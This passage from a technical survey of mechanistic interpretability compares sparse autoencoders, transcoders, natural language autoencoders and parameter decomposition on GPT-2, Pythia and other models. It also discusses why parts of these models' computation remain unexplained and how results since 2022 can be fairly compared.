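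The simulator may be partly to blame. Llama 3.1 8B, a similar model, scored only 27% on the intruder test, against 65% for the human testers, so a model of this size may often fail to apply a good label. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave higher simulation scores than Llama 3.1 70B for the same kind of explanation. Making hundreds of millions of predictions with a stronger simulator would cost far more, at least at the prices of the time.

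Other errors would remain even with an ideal reader. EleutherAI describes a Pythia latent that is active on scattered function words and punctuation with nothing obvious in common. It raises the scores of "her", "she" and similar words, so its effect is easy to state. But to predict its activation from that label, the simulator would have to predict when Pythia will give female pronouns higher scores, which means reproducing much of the computation that the label was supposed to explain. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues tested labels based on effects in Gemma 2 9B and found that latents with low fuzzing scores tended slightly to have effects that were easier to explain.

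### Natural language autoencoders

No study from 2026 appears to have repeated the Pythia experiment and beaten zero ablation. Research on describing activations in words has instead moved towards training the model that writes the descriptions. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic trained two copies of a language model together. One copy receives an activation and writes a description of it, and the other rebuilds the activation from the description alone. The pair's score is the fraction of variance explained, which is one minus the FVU.

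*How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that Anthropic reached 0.75, and its own replication reached 0.70 on a Qwen model with a fifth as much data. Text descriptions can therefore carry much more information about an activation than always guessing the average would. But this task is easier than the one Paulo and Belrose set. The describer sees the activation and writes a new text each time, while a label for a latent is written once and has to predict activations on text that its writer never saw. The score also measures variance, not the effect on the model's predictions.

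The training reward raises a further doubt because it favors any text from which the second copy can rebuild the activation, whether or not a person would find the text true. *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation*, a post on the forum LessWrong, claims that the descriptions are mostly confabulated under the original reward and proposes a different one. The full paper is still in preparation.

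## Splitting all the weights of a small model

SAEs, transcoders and written labels all describe activations, which are the results of a model's computation. Parameter decomposition instead tries to explain the weights, which carry out that computation, by splitting them into parts. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), an early version of the method, the parts must sum to the original weights, as few of them as possible should be enough to reproduce the model's behaviour on a given input, and each should be simple.

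Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) extended the method to a whole language model in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. They trained their own model on a subset of the Pile instead of using a GPT-2 or a Pythia. It has four layers, the same width as GPT-2 small, and 67 million parameters, about as many as the smallest Pythia. They did not split the table that converts tokens to vectors, which holds more than half of the parameters. The other 28 million or so are in 24 matrices, six per layer, and they split all of these at once.

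### Rank-one parts and the Δ-component

Each weight matrix $W$ becomes a sum,

$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^\top + \Delta .$$

Each product $u_c v_c^\top$ is a rank-one matrix called a subcomponent. Multiplying an incoming activation by it gives $u_c$ scaled by the activation's dot product with $v_c$. A weight matrix can have more subcomponents than dimensions, so the subcomponents can match features in superposition. The Δ-component is the difference between the weight matrix and the sum of its subcomponents. Including it makes the sum exact by definition, much as error nodes make an attribution graph exact. Training penalises its size and always treats it as unnecessary to the model.

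Training repeats these steps:

1. Run the original model on some text and record the inputs to all 24 matrices.
2. Pass these to a separate network, the causal importance function. For each token it gives every subcomponent a value $g_c$ between 0 and 1, where 1 means that the model needs the subcomponent there and 0 means that it does not.
3. Pick a number $r_c$ between 0 and 1 for each subcomponent, and multiply the subcomponent by
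$$m_c = g_c + (1-g_c)\,r_c .$$
Needed subcomponents stay at full strength, while unneeded ones can take any strength from zero to full.
4. Run the model with the altered matrices and measure the KL divergence between its predictions and the original ones.
5. Adjust the subcomponents and the importance function to reduce the divergence, while keeping the importance values low.

Half of the weight on the divergence goes to runs with random values of $r_c$, and half to runs in which a second optimiser chooses the $r_c$ that do the most damage. This adversarial ablation is the main addition to the 2025 method. Bushnaq and colleagues also added a penalty on subcomponents that the model needs often, because one rank-one matrix can otherwise serve two unrelated functions.

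A test that only switches off all the unneeded parts together is easy to cheat. Someone could invent a separate small part for every training text, chosen so that it alone gives the right output for that text. These parts would pass, but they would be a lookup table unrelated to how the model works. If the test instead lets the other parts be on at any strength, the invented parts interfere with one another and the output goes wrong.

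A decomposition that passes the stricter test also lets researchers combine explanations. If one set of parts accounts for the model's output on one text and another set accounts for its output on a second, the model should give the right output on both texts when it runs with both sets. Bushnaq and colleagues hope to work up from single prompts to the whole model this way.

The causal importance function is itself a large unexplained network. Its published dimensions imply about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model under study. At each position in a passage, it uses tokens that come later, which the language model cannot do. The original model runs without this function, but anyone who wants the list of parts needed for a new text has to run it, and its outputs come with no readable explanation.

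### What the loss shows

Training the decomposition started with 38,912 subcomponents and left about 10,000 in use. The model needs 205 of them on an average token, or eight or nine per matrix. The table shows the loss on held-out text when different selections of subcomponents replace all 24 matrices, without the Δ-component. It also shows how much pretraining compute each selection recovers, measured along the model's own training run.

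| Subcomponents in the model | Loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All, at full strength | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| All, with unneeded ones at random strengths | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only those with importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| All, each multiplied by its importance | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

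When every subcomponent is on and only the Δ-component is missing, the loss rises by 0.01, so the probability of the correct token falls by about 1% on a geometric average. This small rise cancels the improvement from the last 18% of training, because the loss curve had become almost flat. The last 17,600 of the 100,000 training steps, covering about nine billion tokens, lowered the loss by only about 0.01, while the last 90,000 steps lowered it by 0.28 in total.

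The percentages are probably a little too high. The learning rate was still falling when the original model passed a loss of 2.72, and a shorter run with its own schedule would probably have reached that loss with less compute.

The row for importance above 0 is the closest to a readable explanation, because it keeps only the parts marked as needed. It leaves a gap of 0.23 in the loss and recovers 11.8% of the compute. Random strengths give a better result partly because they leave about half of each unneeded part in the model on average. Bushnaq and colleagues say they could have made the scores for needed parts alone almost perfect by training on them directly, but that the decomposition would not have captured more of the model's computation.

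Bushnaq and colleagues compare their 8–27% with the 10% that an SAE at one layer of GPT-4 recovered. Their test is harder because it replaces every layer's attention and MLP weights at once. But GPT-4 and a 67-million-parameter model have very different loss curves, and the researchers warn that the comparison assumes the two models used their compute about equally well.

### Searching for the worst ablation

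To test the finished decomposition, Bushnaq and colleagues let a fresh optimiser look for the most damaging strengths for the unneeded parts, on 128 passages of 512 tokens. It had to use the same strength for a given part in every passage. The KL divergence from the original model rose with the number of steps it took:

| Optimisation steps | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
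| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

Random strengths give a divergence of about 0.24. A model that gave every token in the vocabulary the same probability would have a divergence of roughly 8, since its loss would be 10.8 and the original's is 2.7. After 160 steps, the optimiser has therefore made the model far worse than uniform guessing by changing only parts that the importance function had marked as unneeded. Decompositions trained without the adversarial penalty also had worse-than-chance settings. The penalty made such settings harder to find but did not eliminate them.

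Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness is the wrong goal. In a model with superposition, idle circuits still add a little interference to the output. Suppose 1,000 idle circuits each add either +0.01 or −0.01 at random. Their sum is typically about 0.3, which the model can tolerate. An optimiser that removes every negative contribution and keeps every positive one raises the sum to about 5. This changes the output drastically, but it would be odd to conclude that the model was using all 1,000 circuits. Making the optimiser use the same strengths in every passage limits this kind of selection and pushes it towards flaws that affect many texts.

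They propose a practical standard instead. If someone removes the parts that handle biology, the model should behave as before on everything else, and it doesn't matter much if some contrived combination of removals would break it. This standard is reasonable, but it isn't quantitative. They don't know how robust a decomposition must be for explanations of single prompts to combine into an explanation of the whole model, so nobody can yet be sure that their explanations do. They expect that decompositions can be made much more robust than theirs.

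One of their examples shows how much a gentler test can miss. Given the text "< u , v", the model predicts a closing angle bracket with probability 0.547. The team searched for the smallest set of subcomponents that still made this prediction with everything else removed, and found 14. The same 14 failed completely when an optimiser adversarially set the strengths of the rest. For the same text cut off after "u", a search that included adversarial strengths kept 162 subcomponents. In the post announcing the method, narrated on the podcast LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2026), the team suggests that this casts doubt on most of the subnetworks that other methods have found. Most of the circuit tests described earlier also use one fixed replacement for everything outside the circuit.

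### Attention patterns in terms of parts

Attribution graphs built from transcoders treat attention patterns as given. Parameter decomposition splits the matrices that produce them. Leaving aside the encoding of position, the score that a head gives to position $s$ from position $t$ becomes

$$\sum_{c,c'} (v_{Q,c}\cdot h_t)\,(u_{Q,c}\cdot u_{K,c'})\,(v_{K,c'}\cdot h_s),$$

where $c$ runs over the subcomponents of $W_Q$ and $c'$ over those of $W_K$, and the $u$ vectors include only the entries that belong to that head. Each term is a pair of parts, one that reads the current token and one that reads an earlier token.

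In the second layer, one query part responds to forms of "to be" and similar verbs, and one key part responds to "it". Together they detect phrases such as "it is". Another pair, which the model needs on nearly every token, directs attention to recent tokens. This computation is spread over several heads. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed the pair's contribution to the attention scores, attention to recent tokens disappeared in all the heads that had attended strongly to them. Researchers usually attribute this behavior to a "previous token head", and one head in the model does show it most strongly, but an account that names only that head would miss some of the computation.

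They say this explanation is still incomplete. Their graphs show how strongly one part influences another on a given prompt, but not the function that connects them, so nobody could compute the model's output from the graph alone. Splitting the matrices also doesn't explain what happens when many parts feed the same MLP neuron and its nonlinear function combines them, and they have only preliminary results on that.

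### Parameter decomposition against transcoders

Bushnaq and colleagues compared their parts with transcoders by replacing all four MLP layers of the model at once. The parts raised the loss less than the transcoders did at the same sparsity when the transcoders had standard training, in which each learns to match the activations at its layers. This held whether they measured sparsity by active parts per matrix, active parts per MLP reconstruction or active parameters.

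The comparison favours parameter decomposition because that method trains on the model's final output. The researchers therefore also trained transcoders on the final output, either with inputs that contained the errors of earlier transcoders or with the original model's clean inputs. They then tested every version under both conditions. The table gives the increases in loss for transcoders that each cover one layer.

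| Method | Tested with errors carried forward | Tested with clean inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained with errors carried forward | 0.32 at best | 1.6–2.2 |
| Transcoders trained with clean inputs | 2.9–3.5 | 0.18 at best |
| Parameter decomposition | 0.32–0.42 | 0.32–0.42 |

Parameter decomposition loses its advantage when the transcoders are tested the way they were trained, but the transcoders break down under the other condition. A transcoder that had learned what its MLP layer does would work under both. These seem to have also learned to compensate for a particular pattern of errors, which lowers the loss without explaining the layer. Cross-layer transcoders had the same weakness.

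The number of parts also depends less on the researcher's choices than it does with transcoders. Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of subcomponents at the start of training from half to four times the original number, and between 6,500 and 7,000 remained in use each time, by a slightly stricter count than the one above. The number of transcoder latents in use, however, grew almost in proportion to dictionary size.

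The parts themselves are less stable than their number. Across training runs with different random seeds, the average cosine similarity between a part's reading or writing direction and its closest match was about 0.5, compared with 0.81 for ordinary transcoders that each cover one layer. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have many equally good decompositions.

### The weights of GPT-2 small

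Before 2026, researchers had applied the stochastic method to one layer of GPT-2 small but had not tested the result with adversarial ablation. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) splits all 72 of the model's attention and MLP matrices into 6,144 parts each, or 442,368 in total.

Their method ties each part to a feature in the activations. A sparse encoder reads the residual stream, as in an SAE, and each latent also acts as the switch for one rank-one part. If $x$ is the input to a matrix, the reconstruction of its output is

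$$\hat y = \sum_c g_c\,(v_c\cdot x)\,u_c ,$$

where $g_c$ is 1 if latent $c$ is active and 0 otherwise. Training compares $\hat y$ with the matrix's true output $Wx$, instead of waiting for the effect on the final prediction. The learning signal therefore doesn't have to pass through all the later layers, which makes the method easier to use on large models.

Cao and colleagues compared the two methods on one matrix from each of three models, using the intruder test with a language model as the judge. Random guessing would score 0.20 on this test.

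| Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation-grounded parts | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Bushnaq and colleagues' method | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 |

On the two larger models, the older method produced parts that could be recognised no better than chance. This result conflicts with the method's announcement, which called the approach "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale". However, the method needs careful tuning of several settings, and a rival team may not have found the best ones.

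The parts for GPT-2 small also partly explain why the S-inhibition heads in the indirect object circuit attend to the second mention of the repeated name, a question Wang and colleagues left open. In head 8.6, Cao and colleagues found one query part and one key part that contribute strongly to this attention. The key part receives what a duplicate token head and an induction head wrote earlier. Removing the pair from the weights greatly reduced the attention to the name. However, the induction head's part represents "token following a name", while the circuit needs something closer to "token following John", and several parts that behave alike are only partly understood.

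The comparisons cover how recognisable the parts are, how much they overlap, and how precisely someone can edit the model with them. They do not measure the loss when the whole model runs on its parts, so they do not show how much of GPT-2 small the parts account for. Cao and colleagues also dropped the requirements that the parts sum to the original weights and that the unneeded ones can be on at any strength, after finding that these requirements had mixed or harmful effects. Without the first requirement, nothing in the training keeps the equivalent of the Δ-component small. The 442,368 parts are the most detailed inventory of GPT-2 small's weights so far, but they are not evidence that little is missing from it.

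### Single weights and neurons as parts

A learned decomposition would be unnecessary if the model's own units were readable enough. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested the smallest of these units, individual weights, in a transformer trained to have sparse weights so that it would be easier to interpret. They found that only 12–31% of the weights had a single short description of what the model uses them for.

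Neurons are the obvious next choice, and Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) found that neurons do better than their reputation suggests in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*. The researchers kept only the most active neurons of an MLP layer on each token, about as many as a transcoder has active latents, and set the rest to zero. In Gemma 3 4B this alone failed badly, with a fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) above 1, which is worse than always returning the layer's average output. After they trained one matrix to correct the pruned layer's output, the model's predictions were closer to the original's than with a transcoder, by KL divergence, though the FVU was still much higher than the transcoder's. The result held across models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families.

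So some of the variance that a transcoder reconstructs has little effect on the model's predictions, and reconstructing it may account for part of a low FVU. The neurons' advantage also depends on the correction matrix, which has no description of its own and so is an unexplained part of the replacement, like the skip connection in the transcoder for Pythia-160M.

Many transcoder latents are copies of neurons. Across 13 public transcoders, latents whose reading and writing directions both closely matched those of a single neuron made up roughly half of all latent activity in late layers. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the agreement between the whole transcoder and the MLP in how the output responds to small changes in the input was about 0.3, where 1 is perfect. The neuron-like latents alone also reached about 0.3, while the others reached only 0.05. The others were also less likely to reappear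 when Shabalin and Piotrowski retrained the transcoder from a different random start.

Transcoders still do some things that neurons cannot. When Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for a unit that responds to a particular two-word phrase, the best transcoder latent was active on the phrase in 75.6% of cases at its strongest activation, and the best neuron in almost none. Neurons also become harder to interpret when their weaker activations are included along with the strongest. The tests did not include GPT-2 or Pythia, whose MLP layers are simpler than the gated ones in the tested models, so it is unknown whether about 50 neurons per layer would stand in for GPT-2 small's MLPs equally well.

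## Why some computation resists explanation

Every test so far has left part of these models unexplained, and researchers disagree about why. The dictionaries of features may lack rare ones. Some features may not be single directions, or different circuits may need different dictionaries. Part of the computation may have no short description, or the tools may miss descriptions that exist. Several of these explanations could be true at once, but they imply different things about what better methods could achieve.

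### Rare features missing from the dictionary

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) has a fixed number of latents, and training uses them for whatever most reduces the average reconstruction error. A concept that appears once in a billion tokens barely affects that average. O'Neill and colleagues cite an Anthropic study of Claude 3 Sonnet. The model could name every London borough when asked, but an SAE with 34 million latents had latents for only about 60% of them. If missing features are the main cause of the error, the error should keep falling as SAEs grow, and an SAE trained on one subject should do better on that subject than a general one.

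Larger dictionaries do help, but less and less. Shi and colleagues quote a curve that Engels, Smith and Tegmark fitted to SAEs at layer 20 of the larger Gemma 2 model. With $n$ latents,

$$\mathrm{FVU} \approx 0.186 + 2.708\,n^{-0.317}.$$

This gives 0.31 for 16,384 latents and 0.22 for a million, so 64 times as many latents remove about 30% of the error. If the curve held at every size, even an arbitrarily large dictionary would leave 60% of the error at 16,384 latents.

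A lower error in a larger SAE also doesn't prove that the new latents are features the smaller SAE had missed. Shi and colleagues describe a test on artificial activations scattered around two centres, so there were only two features to find. A randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 latents still scored better than the best dictionary of two on reconstruction error and sparsity penalty combined, because the extra latents divided up the scatter.

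Training SAEs on one subject helps more. O'Neill and colleagues' medical SAEs explained 15–20% more variance than general-purpose SAEs at every level of sparsity, with no more latents. Suppose a general-purpose SAE leaves 30% of the variance unexplained. A medical SAE would leave 10–15% if the gain is in percentage points, or 16–20% if it is relative. The medical SAEs had latents for taste sensations and infectious mononucleosis, while the example latents from a general-purpose SAE include ones for "often" and for forms of "get".

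Some of this gain may come from repetitive text. About 183,000 of the 195,000 medical examples come from one collection of exam questions that all have the same format. *Decoding Dark Matter* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2024) reports a related problem in physics, where an SAE trained repeatedly on a small sample improved on similar text but got worse on questions in another format.

Their main method avoids this by using the small sample only to search for more text. They took a general SAE for Google's original 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, found 13.9 million tokens of web text related to physics, and trained the SAE further on those. At the same L0, the model predicted physics papers better with this SAE in place than with one trained further on general web text.

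Muhamed and colleagues also tested Pythia-70M, using a classifier that reads the model's activations to tell professors from nurses. Every professor in its training biographies was male and every nurse female, so the classifier relied on gender. The researchers used balanced biographies to identify the latents most responsible for this, then removed them. Accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of gender and profession rose from 24.4% to 76.0% with general SAEs, and to 88.5% with SAEs trained further on retrieved biographies. The specialised SAEs had 908 active latents, compared with 602 in the general ones, and the extra latents accounted for part of what the error nodes had held. But after the researchers retrained the classifier, the two versions scored 89.0% and 89.5%, so the extra latents were not essential for this task.

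### Features that are not single directions

A latent has one direction and one strength, but the natural way to store a cycle, such as the days of the week, is a circle, which takes two dimensions. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, call a feature with several dimensions irreducible if no rotation splits it into parts that vary independently or are never active together. They searched for such features in GPT-2 small by grouping Bloom's latents into 1,000 clusters with similar directions and plotting what each cluster reconstructed. At layer 7, they found the days of the week, the months and the years of the 20th century, each arranged in order around a circle.

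An SAE tends to break up a circle. If only two latents covered its plane, both would usually have to be active, which the sparsity penalty discourages. Training therefore tends to place many latents around the circle and activate the nearest. Suppose there are $n$ evenly spaced latents, the activations are spread evenly around the circle, and one latent is active at a time. The share of the circle's variance left unexplained is

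$$\frac12 - \frac{\sin(2\pi/n)}{4\pi/n} \approx \frac{\pi^2}{3n^2},$$

or about 6% with seven latents and 0.8% with twenty. The reconstruction is good, but anyone reading the list of latents would see twenty unrelated entries instead of one circle. Shi and colleagues report a similar pattern in Llama 3.1 8B, where SAEs needed far more latents to cover a curved feature than the number of dimensions it occupies.

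It is unclear whether GPT-2 small uses the circles in which it represents days and months. When Engels and colleagues asked it questions such as which day comes two days after Monday, it got 8 of 49 right on days and 10 of 144 on months, about what guessing would give. Mistral 7B got 31 right on days and 125 on months, so they tested the circle in that model. They set an activation's position on the circle to that of a different day and replaced the rest of the activation with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. A circle found by clustering SAE latents worked nearly as well as one fitted directly, so the SAE had kept the information but split it across latents.

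The weekday circle may also be simpler than it looks. Engels and colleagues found that phrases such as "very late on Monday" moved Mistral's activation towards Tuesday, suggesting that the circle might represent continuous time. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this in Llama 3.1 8B, with some checks in Mistral 7B and GPT-2 XL. In Llama, clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as far. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the hour the model predicted by less than 0.02 hours.

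When Gupta and colleagues moved the activation steadily around the circle at an early layer, later layers changed in steps, with little change near each day and rapid change in between. In web text, the activations formed seven clusters after the researchers removed the shift that the surrounding words caused equally for all seven days. In GPT-2 XL, the steps were clear mainly when the activation moved along the circle itself.

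If the weekday circle is seven separate states, seven latents can describe it with little loss, and circular features account for less of what remains unexplained than the plots suggest. But weekdays are a favourable case for latents because there are only seven, and Gupta and colleagues did not test continuous properties such as colour. Engels and colleagues found few interpretable circles among their 1,000 clusters, and could not tell whether such circles are rare or their method missed some.

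### Circuits that need different dictionaries

Lucius Bushnaq, first author of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, argues that even a perfect dictionary of single directions could leave a model unexplained. Most SAE work assumes that each feature is one number, that a circuit can read it off along a direction, and that the activation is the sum of all the features. Bushnaq points out that the last assumption doesn't follow from the other two.

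In his example, a model stores a thousand animals in a 50-dimensional part of its activations. The fifty axes $b_j$ stand for attributes such as size and furriness. Each animal has its own direction, a fixed mixture of the attributes:

$$a_i = \sum_{j=1}^{50} A_{ij}\, b_j ,$$

where the entries $A_{ij}$ are typically about $1/\sqrt{50}$, or 0.14, in size. Some circuits read animal directions, for example to look up facts about elephants. Others read attribute directions, for example to connect furry animals with allergies. When a text mentions an elephant, the activation in this space is $a_{\text{elephant}}$. That one vector is also the sum of the elephant's attributes, so adding the animal and its attributes together would give twice the activation.

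Either dictionary reconstructs the activation perfectly, but each one makes some circuits look complicated:

- With the attributes as latents, the elephant circuit has fifty inputs, each supplying about $0.14 \times 0.14$, or 2%, of the total.
- With the animals as latents, the allergy circuit has a thousand inputs, one for each animal.
- With both sets at half strength, the elephant circuit gets half its input from the elephant latent and half from the fifty attributes, so both kinds of circuit look complicated.

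Reconstruction error cannot reveal this problem. An attribution graph for a single prompt could also miss it, because for a text about one rabbit it would show only one input to the allergy circuit. The other 999 would appear only when someone tried to describe the circuit on all texts.

One objection is that the attributes are the real units and an elephant is only a common combination of them. A model that stored animals this way could not tell an elephant from another animal with exactly the same attributes. Bushnaq accepts this limit but replies that a circuit that looks up facts about elephants still reads one direction, so a list of attributes would never make that circuit simple. The model could also represent a tiny elephant by adding the directions for "tiny" and "elephant", though with some interference.

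Nobody appears to have shown that GPT-2 or Pythia contains such a case. The argument is still a reason to start from the weights, where each circuit can have its own directions, and it partly motivates parameter decomposition. Goodfire's greater-than experiment loosely fits the argument, since the latents looked like special cases while the neurons made a general comparison. Other explanations also fit the result.

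### Dense, noisy or memorised structure

Part of the activation may be dense, with a value on every token, as position in the text has. The master's thesis *Towards More Interpretable AI With Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, 2025) suggests that SAEs systematically miss dense features, which would explain why larger SAEs fail on the same tokens as smaller ones. But features too rare for any of these SAEs to learn would produce the same pattern. A better test would be to give the SAE a separate dense channel and check whether it does better on those tokens.

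Unexplained activity that is only noise would matter less, since an explanation could leave it out without harm. SAE errors affect the model's predictions, so they are not all noise, but a large error can still contain a large harmless part. Shi and colleagues split each concept's vector in a proprietary model into two parts. The first part was a combination of a few directions that make the model more likely to produce particular words, and it held only 6–7% of the variance. When the researchers swapped this part between two concepts, the second concept appeared among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the other part. The experiment covers one kind of task, and nobody has independently repeated it.

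Memorised facts resist explanation for a different reason. One person's birthday can't be worked out from another's, so a model that has memorised a thousand birthdays has learned a table that can't be fully described in much less space than the table itself. A larger dictionary could hold more entries, but it would not reduce them to a rule. Nobody appears to have measured how much of the unexplained computation in GPT-2 or Pythia comes from memorised material. Pythia would suit such a test because its training text is public.

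### Tools that miss known answers

Nobody knows the true features of an ordinary language model, so a poor reconstruction could come from the model or from the method. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) used simple children's stories to train a five-layer model whose true features are known. Each MLP layer has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active on each token contribute to the output. The output is a sum of eight known vectors, which is the form an SAE assumes.

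These neurons are much easier to describe than ordinary ones. Given only a neuron's description, a language model correctly identified which texts activate the neuron 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for neurons in an ordinary transformer with the same loss and 50% for guessing. Some predictions by the model containing these neurons also have short explanations. Eleven neurons were enough to reproduce 95% of the probability that it gave to "eat" after "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", and 50 or fewer were enough for 14 of 15 other prompts.

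Korznikov and colleagues then trained an SAE and a transcoder on the middle layer, giving each the correct numbers of total and active latents. For every true output vector, they found the most similar direction each method had learned.

| Method | Normalised reconstruction error | Average similarity to the true vectors |
|---|---|---|
| SAE | 0.038 | 0.465 |
| Transcoder | 0.010 | 0.709 |

The SAE explained about 96% of the variance, but its closest match to a true vector was typically about 60 degrees away, a cosine similarity of 0.5. Random directions would score about 0.24, so the SAE beat chance but was far from the right dictionary. The transcoder did better, and its similarity remained at least 1.5 times the SAE's when the researchers changed the number of active latents or the sparsity method. This is probably because it has to predict the layer's output from its input, which rules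 out many dictionaries that merely fit the output. Its form also resembles the layer's own, which could have favoured it.

Both methods started with the true number of features and the true sparsity, which no one studying GPT-2 knows. Even so, the transcoder's typical match was 45 degrees off. The model is tiny and its stories are simple, so the exact numbers may not carry over.

Korznikov and colleagues also trained an ordinary layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate the sparse layer. Each ordinary neuron combined about 150 of the sparse neurons, many of them unrelated. This is good evidence that compression can produce polysemantic neurons in a language model, as well as in the toy networks where researchers first saw the effect.

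SAEs also fell well short in other tests where the right answers were known. Shi and colleagues report that, in a transformer trained on chess games, the best SAEs scored 0.48 for recovering properties of the board, while simple classifiers trained on the same activations scored 0.98. In a test on artificial data with 3,200 true directions, two kinds of SAE explained about 67% of the variance but found only three of the directions, while a TopK SAE found 99.9% of them. When some features were much more common than others, no type of SAE found more than 43%.

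The sparsity penalty can make an SAE learn latents that don't match the model's features. Suppose one feature, with direction $w_1$, means "starts with S", and another, with direction $w_2$, means "the word *short*" and is active only when the first is. An SAE that matched these features would activate two latents on "short". An SAE can lower its penalty by learning a *short* latent that writes $w_1 + w_2$ and turning the S latent off on that word. The reconstruction is still perfect, but the S latent now has an exception that the model's feature doesn't have. Researchers found this in Gemma 2 2B, where a latent for words beginning with S did not activate on "short".

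Some of the increase in loss may also arise because the rest of the model was not trained on reconstructed activations. Engels kept an SAE fixed and trained the surrounding model to match its original predictions. This removed 30–55% of the increase, so the reconstruction contained some information that the original layers could not use. But the retrained model is no longer the one the SAE was meant to explain.

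### Whether everything a model does is a feature

In his 2024 essay *The "Strong" Feature Hypothesis Could Be Wrong*, Lewis Smith of Google DeepMind questioned whether a full list of a model's features and the circuits between them would explain everything the model does. That claim is the strong version of the hypothesis. There is good evidence for the weak version, that many features are directions in a model's activations. Finding more interpretable latents supports the weak version but doesn't establish the strong one.

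Smith uses the philosopher Daniel Dennett's example of a chess program that tends to bring its queen out early. Knowing this helps an opponent predict the program's moves, but no part of the program contains a rule about the queen. The tendency results from everything else the program does. A language model may have many tendencies like this, which no list of its features would include.

The usual reply is that sparse methods need only be useful. A researcher can use latents to find and remove an unwanted behaviour without believing that latents make up the whole model, as Muhamed and colleagues did with the gender-biased classifier. The evidence that these methods are useful is mixed. Shi and colleagues report comparisons in which simpler methods beat SAEs at detecting known concepts and at steering the model's output. Classifiers built on latents also did worse on average than ordinary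 ones, even with scarce data or noisy labels, where SAEs might have been expected to help. Whether the methods are useful is also a separate question from how much of the model they explain.

### Which explanations allow a residue of zero

If missing rare features were the only problem, a large enough dictionary would reduce the residue to zero. That dictionary could be impractically large, since a concept that appears once in a billion tokens may need an SAE with about a billion latents. Better tools could also remove residue from poor training or the wrong sparsity penalty. But GPT-2, unlike Korznikov and colleagues' model, was not built to have a short explanation, so it may not have one.

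Adding latents can make the reconstruction error for a multidimensional feature arbitrarily small, but the description is complete only if the method can treat a feature such as a circle as one unit. No improvement to a single dictionary of activations would solve Bushnaq's problem, though a method based on the weights could. A dense channel could carry everything an SAE misses, which would reduce the error to zero but leave the channel's contents unexplained. An explanation of memorised facts would need to be about as long as the list of facts.

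Smith's objection is the hardest to test with the measures described so far. A replacement built entirely from readable features could reproduce GPT-2 small's output exactly, with a residue of zero on every measure, and a person reading the list of features might still be unable to say why the model tends to behave as it does.

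## Whether the unexplained part has shrunk since 2022

Wang and colleagues' 2022 circuit kept 87% of GPT-2 small's score on indirect object identification, while Bushnaq and colleagues' 2026 decomposition recovered 11.8% of a small model's pretraining compute. These figures measure different things on different models, so the lower one does not mean that researchers understood less in 2026. Most other pairs of figures are no easier to compare.

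### What a fair comparison needs

Two measurements can show a trend only if they use the same model, site in the model, sparsity, baseline and data. Changing any one of these can affect the result more than years of improvements in methods have.

Some layers are much easier to reconstruct than others. Yin and colleagues measured Bloom's SAEs at all 12 layers of GPT-2 small and found that the increase in loss ranged from 0.019 at layer 1 to 0.243 at layer 11. Sparsity has an even larger effect. On Pythia-160M, TopK SAEs with 4,096 latents raised the loss by 0.521 with 20 latents active per token and by 0.010 with 640.

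The baseline used to calculate loss recovered can hide differences between SAEs. Bloom's SAEs at layers 2 and 6 of GPT-2 small both have a loss recovered of 98.6%, but the first raises the loss by 0.066 and the second by 0.142. The scores match because zeroing the residual stream raises the loss by about 5 at layer 2 and about 10 at layer 6. Scores can also depend on the test data. Delisle and Tan changed the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) of one Pythia SAE fivefold by testing it on longer passages.

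The table lists one result per row, by the explanation's publication year. The last column names any other row whose result came from testing the same thing in the same way.

| Year | Model and part tested | Explanation | Result | Comparable line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | GPT-2 small, indirect objects | 26 heads (Wang and colleagues) | 87% of logit difference; 99% of answers | Automatic circuit, 2024 (answers only) |
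| 2023 | GPT-2 small, greater-than | 7 heads and 4 MLP layers (Hanna, Liu and Variengien) | 89% of score | None |
| 2023 | GPT-2 XL, every neuron | GPT-4's labels (Bills and colleagues) | 0.3% of neurons scored 0.8 or more | None |
| 2024 | GPT-2 small, indirect objects | Automatic circuit, EAP-IG (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov) | 98% of answers | 26 heads, 2022 |
| 2024 | GPT-2 small, layer 6 | Bloom's ReLU SAE | Loss up by 0.142 | Rational SAE, 2026 |
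| 2024 | GPT-4, one layer | SAE with 16 million latents (Gao and colleagues) | 10% of compute recovered | None |
| 2025 | Pythia-160M, one MLP layer | Written labels (Paulo and Belrose) | 10–15% of compute recovered, about the same as zeros | None |
| 2025 | 18-layer model, one prompt | Cross-layer transcoder (Ameisen and colleagues) | Replacement score 0.61 | None |
| 2026 | GPT-2, one prompt | Cross-layer transcoder (Draye and colleagues) | Replacement score 0.77 | None |
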